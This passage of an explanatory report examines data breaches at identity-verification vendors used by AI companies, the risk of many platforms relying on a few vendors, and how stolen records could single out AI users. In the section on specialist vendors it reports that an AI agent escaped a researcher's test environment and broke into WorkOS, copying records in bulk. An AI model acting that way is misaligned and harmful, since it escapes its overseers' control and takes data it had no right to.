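Both details would fit an intruder using a client's stolen API key to request records in bulk, a flaw that let one account fetch another's records, or a break-in elsewhere in the cloud after which IDScan tightened everything it could. The cause matters to other vendors because they would need better control of clients' logins to guard against stolen keys, and better testing of their own software to find flaws.

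### What thieves can do with the scans

Krebs's record contained six images, showing the front and back of his licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Document readers use infrared and ultraviolet light to check for security features that people cannot normally see. Experts warned that forgers could use a stolen set of these images as a template for fake licences designed to fool those readers. A forger could study the general design on any genuine licence from the same state, so the images are probably most useful for hidden features that differ between holders.

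The scans can also be misused without forging a licence. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security company Cybera who found his own licence on Nexus, pointed out that people often use a licence to prove their identity when opening a line of credit. He also worried about people in hiding, such as those fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection, who can change their names but not their faces. Nexus had licences belonging to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and to an assistant director of the FBI.

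IDScan says it is not aware of any misuse of the data. It presumably means fraud against particular people, since someone was offering the records for sale. Such fraud is hard to trace to its source. One reader commented on Krebs's report that a criminal had used their real licence early in 2026 to remove the security features from their bank account. The reader said they had bought a car from Hertz the year before. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has verified the story, and the thief could have obtained the licence elsewhere. ZeroFox estimated a roughly even chance that the data would spread beyond Nexus.

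### Lawsuits and investigations

Victims began suing within days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* counted at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for eastern Louisiana, seeking damages and better security at the company. The plaintiffs come from California, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, and say that businesses they visited used IDScan's technology, according to eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver’s License Breach* (2026). Zyphe (2026), which also sells identity checks, counted nine suits filed between September 2 and 4.

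IDScan says it is cooperating with the FBI and the US Attorney's Office. On November 23, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other vendors, including Persona, to ask about their data practices. Press coverage up to early December reports no arrest, fine or court judgment.

### What carries over to AI companies' checks

The closest parallel with IDScan is that Persona's organisation-wide automatic deletion is also off by default. An AI company that never requests it could build up old passport images, just as IDScan's clients built up licence scans. Anthropic and OpenAI are less likely to overlook the setting because they have far more legal and technical staff than a dispensary does, but their users cannot check how it is set.

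Online checks also collect more about each person. Most VeriScan records came from ID cards scanned at a counter, sometimes with a webcam photo, but without the selfies and device data that Persona collects. The same number of records stolen from an online vendor would therefore give a thief better material for impersonating each victim.

The IDScan theft could also weaken the AI companies' own checks by giving impostors more real identities to use. The plain scans would be more useful for this than the infrared and ultraviolet images, which would be of little help because an ordinary phone camera doesn't take such pictures. To pass Anthropic's check, an impostor would still have to print a convincing card and defeat the selfie check with a lookalike or a deepfake. This would deter most casual abusers, but a criminal group that already makes forged cards and deepfakes would no longer have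 to find a real person's details to use.

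## How have other identity vendors and their partners exposed records?

IDScan has not explained how its intruder got in, but the causes of several other incidents are better known. Criminals obtained a staff login at one vendor and got into another through its support desk. Researchers found a database with no password, and a test server that revealed a vendor's source code. Some of these incidents ended in theft. In others, outsiders could have reached the records, but nobody has shown that a criminal did. The largest exposed database held a billion records, and no criminal is known to have copied it.

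### AU10TIX: a stolen staff login

AU10TIX, an Israeli vendor, has checked documents and faces for TikTok, Uber, X and other large companies. In June 2024, 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* revealed that a login to an internal AU10TIX system had been available online for more than a year. Researchers at the security firm spiderSilk had found the login, according to TechRadar's *An ID verification service for TikTok, Uber and X*.

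Malware appears to have stolen the login in December 2022, according to the original report, as quoted in Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached, Exposing Private Info* (2024). In March 2023 someone posted it on Telegram, in a file that also held passwords and authentication tokens for the employee's other services, including Salesforce and Okta. 404 Media downloaded the file and matched the name in it to a network operations manager at AU10TIX. The malware was probably an infostealer, according to Malwarebytes' *Driving licences and other official documents leaked by authentication service* (2024). Infostealers copy the passwords and tokens saved on an infected computer, and criminals often resell the stolen data many times.

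The login opened a logging platform, which engineers use to trace software faults. AU10TIX's logs had entries for individual identity checks, which could include a person's name, date of birth, nationality, ID number, document type and a link to a picture of the document. Other fields recorded the results of the check, such as a liveness result with a probability of 0.9486029. Labels such as "uber-carshare-passport" apparently identified the client. A thief could have used the logs to get the pictures and personal details without breaking into the main document store.

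AU10TIX told 404 Media that personal data was "potentially accessible", but that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting it. It said it had notified its customers and was no longer using the system, but didn't say how many people were affected. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because someone who signs in with a stolen password is hard to tell apart from the employee who owns it. By the time of 404 Media's report, the file had been on Telegram for about 15 months. The researcher saw records and gave 404 Media screenshots and some data to verify the finding. Nobody has shown that criminals also accessed records, so this is an exposure and not a confirmed theft.

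Malwarebytes argued that a vendor holding such sensitive data should face serious penalties if login details alone can open an account like this. OpenAI requires a security key for individual Daybreak Blue accounts, which is stronger protection than AU10TIX apparently had on a system that led to other people's driving licences. Malwarebytes also pointed to thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake, one of Persona's sub-processors, in which one criminal used stolen logins to get into several organisations' accounts.

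### Discord: ID photos in a support queue

Users of the messaging platform Discord who disputed its judgement of their age could submit a photo of a government ID for a person to review. According to the digital rights group EFF (2026), Discord handled these photos in the same ticketing system as ordinary support requests. Discord also relied on an outside customer service firm, 5CA.

*Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* (Dissent, 2025) dates the Discord breach to September 20, 2025. The attacker wanted a ransom. Discord disclosed the breach on October 3 and said on October 8 that the attacker may have accessed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) also lists names, email addresses,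 IP addresses, limited billing details and messages to support staff.

The attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos, as well as data on 5.5 million users from 8.4 million support tickets, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Discord called these numbers inflated. One user can send several photos, but 2.1 million photos from the 70,000 users Discord counted would be 30 each, so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong. The attackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Discord had a reason to count conservatively.

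Discord and 5CA also disagree about who was at fault. Discord said in its notice that the incident was "not a breach of Discord" but of 5CA. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* reports 5CA's reply that none of its systems were involved, that it had not handled government IDs for Discord, and that the cause may have been "human error". The hackers said they got in through a support agent's account.

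If the hackers are right, both companies' claims about their own systems could be partly true. An intruder with an agent's login could have opened Discord's ticketing system without accessing 5CA's computers. Discord's notice supports this, since it says Discord responded by revoking the support provider's access to "our ticketing system". But the hackers' account doesn't explain the disagreement about the IDs, since Discord says its vendor used the photos to review age appeals. It also weakens Discord's claim that it was not breached, because the photos would have been in a system that Discord controlled.

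Discord has since stopped sending ID uploads through the ticketing system. By February 2026 it was using dedicated age-check vendors, k-ID in most places and Persona for some users in Britain. EFF considered this an improvement. Appeals remain a weak point for any company that uses automated checks, because a person often has to look at the document when the software gets it wrong. Anthropic's staff can review documents on Persona's platform instead of in a support queue. Suppliers that don't check IDs can also expose a client's user data, as happened to OpenAI in a breach at Mixpanel, its former analytics provider.

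### Sumsub: an intrusion found 18 months later

Sumsub, a vendor whose clients include cryptocurrency exchanges, also had an intrusion. According to its *Security Incident Update* (2026), an attacker sent a malicious attachment through an outside ticketing platform in July 2024 and gained limited access to an internal support environment. Support desks are vulnerable to this kind of attack because their staff have to open files from strangers.

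Sumsub discovered the intrusion during a security review in January 2026. Ndax, a cryptocurrency exchange that uses Sumsub, says in its *Security Notice* that Sumsub detected the intrusion on January 22 and told its clients on February 2. Sumsub published its own notice on February 4.

The data was mostly names, with email addresses or phone numbers in fewer records. Sumsub says that the attacker did not reach ID images, biometric data or its live verification systems. It said a limited number of customer accounts were affected but gave no figure. Stolen contact details are much less dangerous than stolen passports, but they can help scammers pose as the exchange. Ndax warned its users about such scams and added checks that could delay some withdrawals.

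Sumsub discovered the intrusion 18 months after it happened, but says it has found no sign of unauthorised activity after July 2024, so the attacker may have had access for a few weeks or less. *KYC & Identity Verification Breach Tracker* (Frigo, 2026), a list published by the competing vendor Zyphe, treats the full 18 months as dwell time. Sumsub's finding depends on what records of the period still existed in 2026, and the company was still investigating why it had taken so long to notice the intrusion.

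Sumsub (2025) stated that, in a separate incident in March 2025, a contractor for the German gambling company Merkur misconfigured an interface and made Sumsub's API tokens public. Like a stolen API key, such a token may let a stranger request a client's records, depending on its permissions. Sumsub said that no data had leaked on its side and blamed the contractor's negligence. Even if that is correct, a stranger with a token might have obtained users' records without breaching Sumsub's systems, because the requests would have looked legitimate.

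### IDMerit: a database with no password

The largest number of exposed records, 1 billion, comes from researchers working with the news site Cybernews. On November 11, 2025, they found a database open to the internet without a password and told the vendor IDMerit about it, according to Bîzgă (2026), in *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records*. Automated scanners routinely look for databases left open like this.

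Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* describes about one billion sensitive records from at least 26 countries, in a collection of more than three billion that also included system logs. The sensitive records took up about a terabyte and reportedly included full names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identification numbers. The reported fields did not include ID photos or selfies, and a terabyte would be far too small for a billion photos, since it allows about a kilobyte per record.

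IDMerit disputes most of this. It says its platform connects to outside data sources and that it does not own, control or store the data. It says an ethical hacker warned it that some of those sources might have open ports. According to IDMerit, it then reviewed its own systems and found no exposure, and its partners told it that nobody had copied their data. When it asked for a report of the findings, it says, it received a demand for money, which it took as a sign of extortion. Cybernews replied that it had learned of the payment request only after publishing its story, and that its own research team had confirmed the findings.

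The payment request reflects badly on whoever made it, but it doesn't show that the database was secure. IDMerit's claim about ownership matters more because it affects whose data the researchers found. If the database belonged to one of the outside sources that IDMerit consults, most people in it may never have done an identity check with IDMerit. That would fit TechRadar's remark in *Massive global data breach sees over a billion records exposed* that the number of affected users may be low. But the researchers also reported logs of the kind that identity checks produce, which suggests the database was part of a verification system.

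The evidence shows only that the records were accessible, regardless of who owned the database. No theft has been confirmed, and the billion records may cover fewer than a billion people.

### Veriff: ID images taken from the vendor

The Veriff case involved far fewer records, but the evidence of theft is much stronger. Veriff, an Estonian vendor, checked IDs for Total Wireless, a prepaid phone brand owned by Verizon. Total Wireless told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated January 9, that an unauthorised party had obtained data from Veriff's systems. The data included an image of the government ID that each customer had submitted to qualify for a promotion, and in some cases a postal address and date of birth. Total Wireless said its own systems were unaffected.

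The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2026) lists 8,583 people affected by the breach, which took place on November 18, 2025, and gives December 10 as the date of discovery. *McLaughlin v Veriff and Verizon Value dba Total Wireless* (2026), a proposed class action filed on January 21, also gives December 10 as the day Veriff noticed unusual activity. But Total Wireless wrote that this was the day Veriff gave it information about the people affected. Veriff probably found the breach earlier, since it is unlikely to have noticed an intrusion, worked out what the intruder took and identified thousands of victims in one day. The listed discovery date may be the day its client found out.

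The filing attributes the breach to outside hacking, but the letter doesn't explain how the hacker got in. It is also unclear which of Veriff's systems held the images. They could have come from the main document store, or from a copy kept for support or testing. The filing and the letter cover only Total Wireless customers, so they don't show whether the intruder also took other clients' data.

The case is the closest confirmed parallel to an AI company's identity check, because customers sent their IDs to a specialist vendor online. A phone promotion seems too small a benefit to justify losing such an image. An AI user who verifies to unlock a powerful model may benefit more, but the stolen image would be just as useful to a thief.

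### Persona: source code, and what people read into it

The Persona incident attracted the most attention among users of AI services, although no source reports that it exposed any customer's ID. On February 16, 2026, three researchers known as vmfunc, MDLcsgo and DziurwaF announced they had found part of Persona's source code on a public server. The server's address was under withpersona-gov.com, a domain Persona was using to prepare for government work.

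The researchers had found source maps. Companies usually compress the code that a web application runs in the browser, which makes it hard to read. A source map reverses this so that developers can trace an error to the original line of code. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had set up the server on February 4 to test a new computing architecture and had left the source maps accessible to make debugging easier. Persona learned of the researchers' post at 5:10 pm on February 16 and disabled the address 24 minutes later.

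According to Harris, the code contained no customer data, passwords or keys, and every visitor to Persona's dashboard already receives the same code in compressed form. He conceded that Persona had no clear policy on source maps outside its live service and no automated scan to catch them. The main security lesson is that a server under a government-facing address stayed misconfigured for 12 days until outsiders noticed. The lapse would have been much more serious if the server had held real records.

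The researchers read 2,456 files. L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the code included options for 269 checks, facial comparison with people on watchlists, and searches for adverse news in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. It also had an interface for sending US and Canadian financial authorities suspicious activity reports, which banks use to alert them to possible money laundering. L33tz acknowledged that this was unremarkable for software of this kind.

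Some readers drew much stronger conclusions. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* covered the allegation that information from OpenAI users' identity checks went directly to government agencies. L33tz wrote that OpenAI might have created an internal watchlist covering all its users. Part of the evidence was a web address, openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com, which public security certificates show had existed since November 2023. Others saw a link to US immigration enforcement, because the test server was named "onyx" and the agency had bought a surveillance product called Fivecast ONYX. The researchers had found no reference to Fivecast or immigration enforcement in the code.

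vmfunc (2026), in *the watchers, pt. 2*, published an exchange of emails with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. Song wrote that the OpenAI service compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, and stored none of the data sent to it. It did no facial comparison, and Persona sent no data from its OpenAI work to the financial authorities. Banks that use the reporting feature need their own filing credentials. Song explained that the browser code includes every feature Persona offers, whichever ones a client uses. As for "onyx", he said that the name came from a Pokémon.

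Song also wrote that Persona offers facial comparison to other clients because more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons are false. Many people share a name or birth date with someone on a list, he said, and comparing faces can clear up the mistake. By his account, Persona compares faces only if the client has enabled the feature, the person has consented, and the other details already match.

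These answers are plausible, and the sanctions screening fits what the trade press had reported about OpenAI's sign-ups in 2025. But vmfunc could not verify most of them from outside, because browser code can show which functions a platform has but not which ones a particular client uses or where its data goes. The files therefore neither prove nor rule out the allegation about OpenAI users. Nine of the researchers' 18 questions remained unanswered, including whether people are told that Persona's software can compare their selfies with photos of public figures.

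OpenAI did not immediately respond to DL News' request for comment. Persona later added that no client uses all 269 checks, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

Discord denied that it had stopped working with Persona because of the exposed code. Both companies told Gioino (2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*) that the trial had lasted less than a month and had ended before the researchers found the files. HotHardware's *Discord Concludes Persona Age Check Pilot As UK Privacy Concerns Erupt* reports that Discord also said it had fixed the end date in advance. Much of the early coverage had suggested that the discovery or the backlash prompted Discord to end the trial.

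Comments in the code named Persona staff. The researchers published a list of the names, and according to Song, some of the people listed, including interns and new graduates, received violent threats. The researchers then removed the list. Nobody has shown that the incident put any user's passport at risk, but it harmed people who had played no part in the decisions that angered the public.

### How often did the main document store fail?

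| Incident | Way in | Access or exposure | Discovery | Extent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU10TIX | Employee's stolen login to a logging platform | Login stolen December 2022, exposed for over a year | Reported June 2024 | Unknown number of people; links to ID images | Exposure; company saw no evidence of misuse |
| Sumsub | Malicious file sent to the support desk | July 2024 | January 2026 | Undisclosed number; mostly names | Confirmed access |
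| Sumsub and Merkur | API tokens exposed by a client's contractor | By March 2025 | March 2025 | Not given in Sumsub's statement | Sumsub denies a leak on its side |
| Discord and 5CA | Support agent's account, according to the attackers | September 20, 2025 | By October 3, 2025 | ID photos of about 70,000 users | Confirmed access; size and blame disputed |
| IDMerit | Database with no password | Not known | November 11, 2025 | About 1 billion records | Exposure; company denies owning the data |
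| Veriff | Hacking, method undisclosed | November 18, 2025 | December 10, 2025, or earlier | ID images of 8,583 people | Confirmed theft |
| Persona | Source maps on a test server | February 4 to 16, 2026 | February 16, 2026 | 2,456 code files, no customer records reported | Exposure of code only |

Four of the seven publicly known incidents (AU10TIX, Discord and both Sumsub cases) involved logins, support systems or a client's contractor, not a direct attack on a vendor's main document store. Records may have leaked from Veriff's main store, but the public evidence is inconclusive. IDMerit denies that the open database was its own, and the server in the Persona incident held code.

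IDScan lost the licences of at least 13 to 15 million people from its own cloud, according to its preliminary estimate. That is roughly 200 times the number of users whose ID photos Discord says were exposed, and more than 1,500 times the number in the Veriff filing. A vendor's archive may hold nearly everyone's documents, whereas a support desk holds only those that people happened to send it. The AU10TIX logs show that a stolen login to a minor system may also lead to the images in the main one.

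These counts are only a rough guide because they leave out incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. Different kinds of incident also tend to come to light in different ways. Researchers can find an open database by scanning the internet, but they can't see an intruder copying files from a vendor's private network. The Veriff figure is public partly because 13 of the 8,583 victims lived in Maine, which publishes breach filings. Sumsub found its intrusion only because it looked back 18 months later, and a vendor without records from that time might never have found it. IDScan learned of its theft after the seller advertised the data.

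The bias could run in either direction. A vendor may not have to notify anyone about a small leak of names from a support tool, which would make side routes look rarer than they are. Thefts of main archives could also be undercounted, because a thief who uses the copied data privately, without a ransom note or a public sale, leaves outsiders with little to find.

The totals also depend on what people count. Frigo, whose company sells an alternative to central storage, lists seven incidents and includes Persona's, although his published rules exclude cases that exposed no personal data. He also includes a breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which is a client of identity vendors, not a vendor. Other cases are easy to miss, such as a 2024 breach mentioned by Techdirt that leaked more than a million customer records from a vendor that checked IDs for Australian bars. With so few known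 cases, one or two additions could change which method of entry looks most common.

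## Does relying on a few identity vendors create a more valuable target?

Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same supplier, as IDScan's clients did. An identity vendor that stores documents for ten AI companies is clearly a more valuable target than any one of those companies would be. But this may not lead to more stolen records, because the vendor may also be much harder to break into than ten companies that each run their own archive.

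### One break-in, many clients

On November 25, 2026, news broke that someone had stolen the data of about 1.2 million residents and employees of 82 municipalities in Flanders. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) reports that the attacker got into one central server at a company that serves the municipalities' recycling centres. The theft covered an average of fewer than 15,000 people per municipality, so most of the municipalities would hardly have been worth attacking individually.

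*IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI* (Vigna, 2026) treats the IDScan theft as a warning about an entire industry relying on a few vendors. Without IDScan's cloud, a thief who wanted those scans would have had to break into rental counters and dispensaries one at a time. Many of these businesses probably have worse security than IDScan, but a shop with a few thousand scans is not worth much effort.

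Geer, Jardine and Leverett, in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that concentration affects all three parts of cyber risk: the threat (who attacks and how hard they try), the vulnerability (how likely they are to succeed) and the impact (how much harm follows). As a market becomes more concentrated, risk moves to its few large hubs and total risk grows.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on banking, models how attackers choose between individual firms and a shared provider. The provider becomes more valuable to an attacker with every firm that depends on it, and above a certain number of firms, a rational attacker concentrates on the provider. As a hypothetical example, suppose one platform's records are worth $100,000 to a thief and cost $20,000 to steal, for a profit of $80,000, while stealing from a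 well-defended vendor costs $320,000. If the vendor holds the records of four such platforms, the profit is the same $80,000. With five platforms it is $180,000, so the vendor is the better target even though it costs 16 times as much to attack. The monograph's parameters are also illustrative, so its model supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how many clients make a vendor the better target in practice.

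Each AI company may still be choosing its vendor sensibly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British financial firms that build on the same few AI models, argues that concentration turns individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability. When Anthropic chose Persona, it had good reason to consider the risk to Claude users, but much less reason to consider that becoming a customer would make Persona a more attractive target, which also affects the OpenAI users whose documents Persona handles.

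### Why a specialist may still be safer

If ten companies each build an archive of passports, ten teams have to secure, monitor and patch those archives, and most of the teams would be doing so for the first time. A specialist can fix a flaw once for all its clients. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021), a study of the companies that keep websites online, accepts that some consolidation makes security upgrades more efficient but warns that relying on a single organisation creates a single point of failure.

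Using a vendor also keeps identity documents and conversations at separate companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI stored the passports itself, one intruder might find a user's face, legal name and prompts together. The separation helps less if the AI company's staff can open the vendor's records, as Anthropic's can, but a thief would still need to get into two systems.

Persona and its competitors also serve banks and other businesses, so their archives would exist without AI companies. An AI company that stopped using a vendor would make the target smaller but wouldn't remove it. This weakens concentration as an objection to any one AI company's decision, but users whose documents are added to an archive are still at risk if it is breached.

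*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites a 2022 study of financial firms that move their computing to shared cloud providers. In that study's simplified model, the providers must be significantly more resilient than the individual firms for outsourcing to make the whole system more resilient.

Several specialist vendors suffered intrusions in the autumn of 2026, including WorkOS, which supplies sign-in software. A Russian news report, *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026), describes WorkOS as the company guarding the entrance to OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that an internal sales tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a weak credential meant for software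 development. The agent first got in on October 25, and WorkOS noticed on October 30, after the agent had copied records in bulk. The records contained business contacts and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS found that the incident affected only its sales and support systems, and the researcher says the data has since been deleted.

In November, an attacker took over a 1Password employee's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and used it to push malicious code into the company's systems. The attacker copied some customers' names and email addresses but no stored passwords, because 1Password does not have the keys that unlock its customers' vaults (1Password, 2026). Identity vendors can't simply copy this design, since their reviewers and clients need to see the documents. The same month, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had to shut down services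 after an attack exposed the names and scrambled passwords of all its users (The Hacker News, *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services*, 2026).

These cases show that specialising in security doesn't keep intruders out, and that the damage depends heavily on what the company stores and can read. They aren't evidence that specialists are worse than the average company, because breaches at famous security firms get far more press than breaches at ordinary ones.

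### Ten platforms with a million users each

A simple model helps to separate the size of a breach from its likelihood. Suppose ten AI platforms have a million verified users each. If each platform keeps its own store, and each store has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the platforms lose 10 × 2% × 1 million = 200,000 records a year on average. The chance that at least one of them has a breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If they all use one vendor, the result depends on the vendor's own breach rate:

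| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Average records lost per year | Records lost in one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stores, 2% each | 18% | 200,000 | 1 million |
| One vendor, 2% | 2% | 200,000 | 10 million |
| One vendor, 0.5% | 0.5% | 50,000 | 10 million |
| One vendor, 5% | 5% | 500,000 | 10 million |

If a shared vendor and each of ten separate stores have the same 2% annual chance of a breach, sharing the vendor makes breaches rarer and much larger but leaves the average loss unchanged. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is 87% with separate stores and 18% with the vendor. The chance that two or more separate stores are breached in the same year is only about 1.6%, and the chance that all ten are is practically zero.

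A person who uses only one platform has a 2% chance each year of having their documents exposed, whether the platform or a shared vendor stores them. For someone who has verified with three platforms, the annual chance that at least one copy is exposed is 5.9% if the stores are separate, but 2% if one vendor holds all three. People who use several AI services therefore have the most to gain from a shared vendor, provided it's at least as secure as the platforms.

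Ten million records stolen at once might do more harm per person than ten smaller thefts, for example because banks and licensing offices can't handle that many victims. If the harm per record were twice as great, the vendor would need a breach rate below 1% to cause less expected harm than separate stores with breach rates of 2% each. But the harm per person could also be smaller, because thieves can exploit only so many identities before the documents expire. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

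The model also uses a fixed breach rate. If attackers put more effort into larger archives, a vendor's rate might rise from 0.5% with one client towards 5% as it adds more. The rate could also fall, since a vendor with more clients has more money for defence and more to lose from a breach.

Cheaper attacks would weaken the protection that small stores of documents get from being small. In the earlier example of the thief, if AI tools cut the cost of every attack to a tenth, robbing all ten platforms would cost $20,000 in total and bring in $1 million. Keeping the documents in separate places would then add little work for the thief, because software would do most of the extra work.

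Separate stores of identity data may also be breached together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the criminal group Cl0p exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, in 2023. The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 90 million people. Ten AI companies that each stored their users' passports might well use the same database or file-transfer software, in which case their 2% risks would not be independent.

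Such links can be invisible to the companies that depend on them. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gives the example of an application that stores its data with two providers for safety, without knowing that both get their network connection from the same third company. If that company fails, the application loses access to both copies. Identity vendors can be linked in the same way through cloud companies and through one another. Ping Identity, for example, uses Mitek and Veriff.

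The model also assumes that a breach exposes all of a vendor's data. A vendor can give each client separate storage and keys, so that an intruder who gets past one barrier reaches only one client's user data.

But outsourcing leaves some of the clients' own weaknesses in place. Suppose that each year the vendor has a 0.5% chance of a full breach, and each of the ten platforms has a 1% chance that someone steals its login to the vendor and copies its users' records. On average, full breaches would expose 50,000 records a year and stolen logins another 100,000. The total of 150,000 is not far below the 200,000 for separate stores. A client that secures its logins badly can lose most of the benefit of choosing a secure vendor.

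### How many breaches involve a supplier?

The best-known figures come from the telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from almost a hundred contributors each year. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts the share of breaches involving third parties at 48% of more than 22,000 confirmed cases. The share was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The latest figure covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to the web page for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so it includes neither IDScan nor the intrusions of autumn 2026.

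The 48% includes more than cases in which vendors lost their clients' data. According to TechTarget, Verizon also counts breaches through flaws in a supplier's software that the victim runs on its own systems, and breaches in which intruders got from a supplier's network into the victim's. A breach at a company that keeps its own passport archive on purchased software can therefore count toward the figure even if the company uses no identity vendor.

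The figures also don't show that outsourcing makes breaches more likely. Companies use more suppliers than they used to, so a larger share of breaches would involve a supplier even if each supplier were as safe as before. Verizon links the rise to this growing reliance. In the financial sector, which has used identity vendors for longer than AI companies have, the share was 34%, compared with 61% in manufacturing. Closer supervision of banks might explain some of that gap, but Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes also affect comparisons between industries.

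Verizon's data on repairs is a better guide to whether suppliers deserve their clients' trust. Only 23% of third-party organisations fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions found took almost eight months. These figures cover suppliers of every kind, and a good identity vendor may do far better. But the AU10TIX and WorkOS cases both involved login weaknesses, so a client has no reason to assume that a vendor skilled at checking passports also stores them securely.

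### Who the records single out

Stolen identity records of AI users include context that other stolen identity records lack, such as who has access to powerful tools and what they do with them. Some of the resulting risks are observed, meaning they have already happened to users of AI services or very similar services. Others are plausible, because each step has happened somewhere but nobody has documented the whole sequence. The rest are speculative.

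A list of AI users has already been stolen from a vendor. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, the analytics company that OpenAI used on its developer website. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, and organisation or user IDs, but no prompts, passwords or government IDs. OpenAI received the affected dataset 16 days after Mixpanel became aware of the attack. OpenAI warned users about phishing and stopped using Mixpanel.

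A list of users with looser safeguards would be worth much more. It could include security researchers, penetration testers, operators of critical infrastructure and government officials. A spy agency could learn from it who works on defending or attacking important systems, and a criminal could use it to choose whose account to hijack. That makes targeted phishing of verified users a plausible risk. Blackmail or physical threats against them are speculative.

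The vendor may not hold the most revealing parts of an application, because applicants for higher access send their evidence through Anthropic's own portal. An in-house or government red team has to give its name, leader and approximate headcount, and may submit a redacted test report. Infrastructure operators in the same programme also show that they appear in their sector's registry. For organisations, the identity check covers the person who applies, so a red team of 75 people may leave only one passport with the vendor. Independent researchers each have to show their own.

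A vendor could still learn something from how a client sets up its checks, as the labels in AU10TIX's logs suggest. If an AI company used a separate, clearly labelled check for its cybersecurity programme, someone who stole the vendor's data could identify those users by the label alone. A neutral label would prevent this with almost no effort. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how it labels such checks, so the risk is plausible but unconfirmed.

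*A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) derives 22 risk factors from 37 real and fictional ID systems. One factor is whether a system creates a new biometric dataset. The paper's example is iris scanning in refugee camps, which creates a set of permanent identifiers for a sensitive population. Security researchers are much less vulnerable than refugees, but a vendor's record of them would also group people by the trait that makes them targets. The framework also covers whether a method other than biometrics would be enough. For a testing firm with a recognised accreditation, a selfie of the employee who fills in the form probably adds little.

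### Joining legal names to prompts

The prompts that Anthropic retains from its cyber programme may describe unfixed flaws in the systems of a tester's clients. The AI company also has to match each vendor result to an account, so some identifier must connect the legal name to the account and its prompts.

Attackers have stolen prompts from AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos planted canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The test revealed breaches at three AI providers and showed that some settings meant to prevent any retention of prompts were ignored. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the theft had gone on for months and that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to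 many models, dropped the three providers.

Attackers also stole chat transcripts from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers reached transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, the note-taking service, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone. A thief who also had the identity records could match such transcripts to legal names if the two datasets shared an identifier. This is plausible, but it requires two thefts, or one intruder inside an AI company that can open its vendor's records.

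A prompt can often be linked to a person without an identity check, because many people mention their own name or employer and paying customers usually leave a card number. The check matters most for careful users, who reveal nothing about themselves in their prompts and whose accounts would not otherwise identify them.

### Legal demands

A vendor is one more company that police, government agencies or the other side in a lawsuit can ask for a person's records. Companies generally have to obey a valid court order in a country where they operate, whatever their privacy policies promise. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* uses the phrase "attractive surveillance targets" for organisations that control too much information. Woodruff and colleagues list increased government access to data among the risks of digital identification.

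An identity vendor is more useful to an investigator who starts with a person and wants to know which services that person uses than to one who already has an account name. A vendor that works for both OpenAI and Anthropic could cover both services in response to one request. An investigator with an account name can go to the AI company, so the vendor adds little beyond a photograph and more certainty about the user's identity. A vendor acting as a processor would normally refer a request to its client, but a court order might not allow this, and the user might never find out about the request.

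A government could plausibly demand one user's records, and identity checks are partly meant to allow this. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, a verified name helps the police find them. Routine transfer of all AI users' records to a government is speculative, and the allegation against Persona remains unproven.

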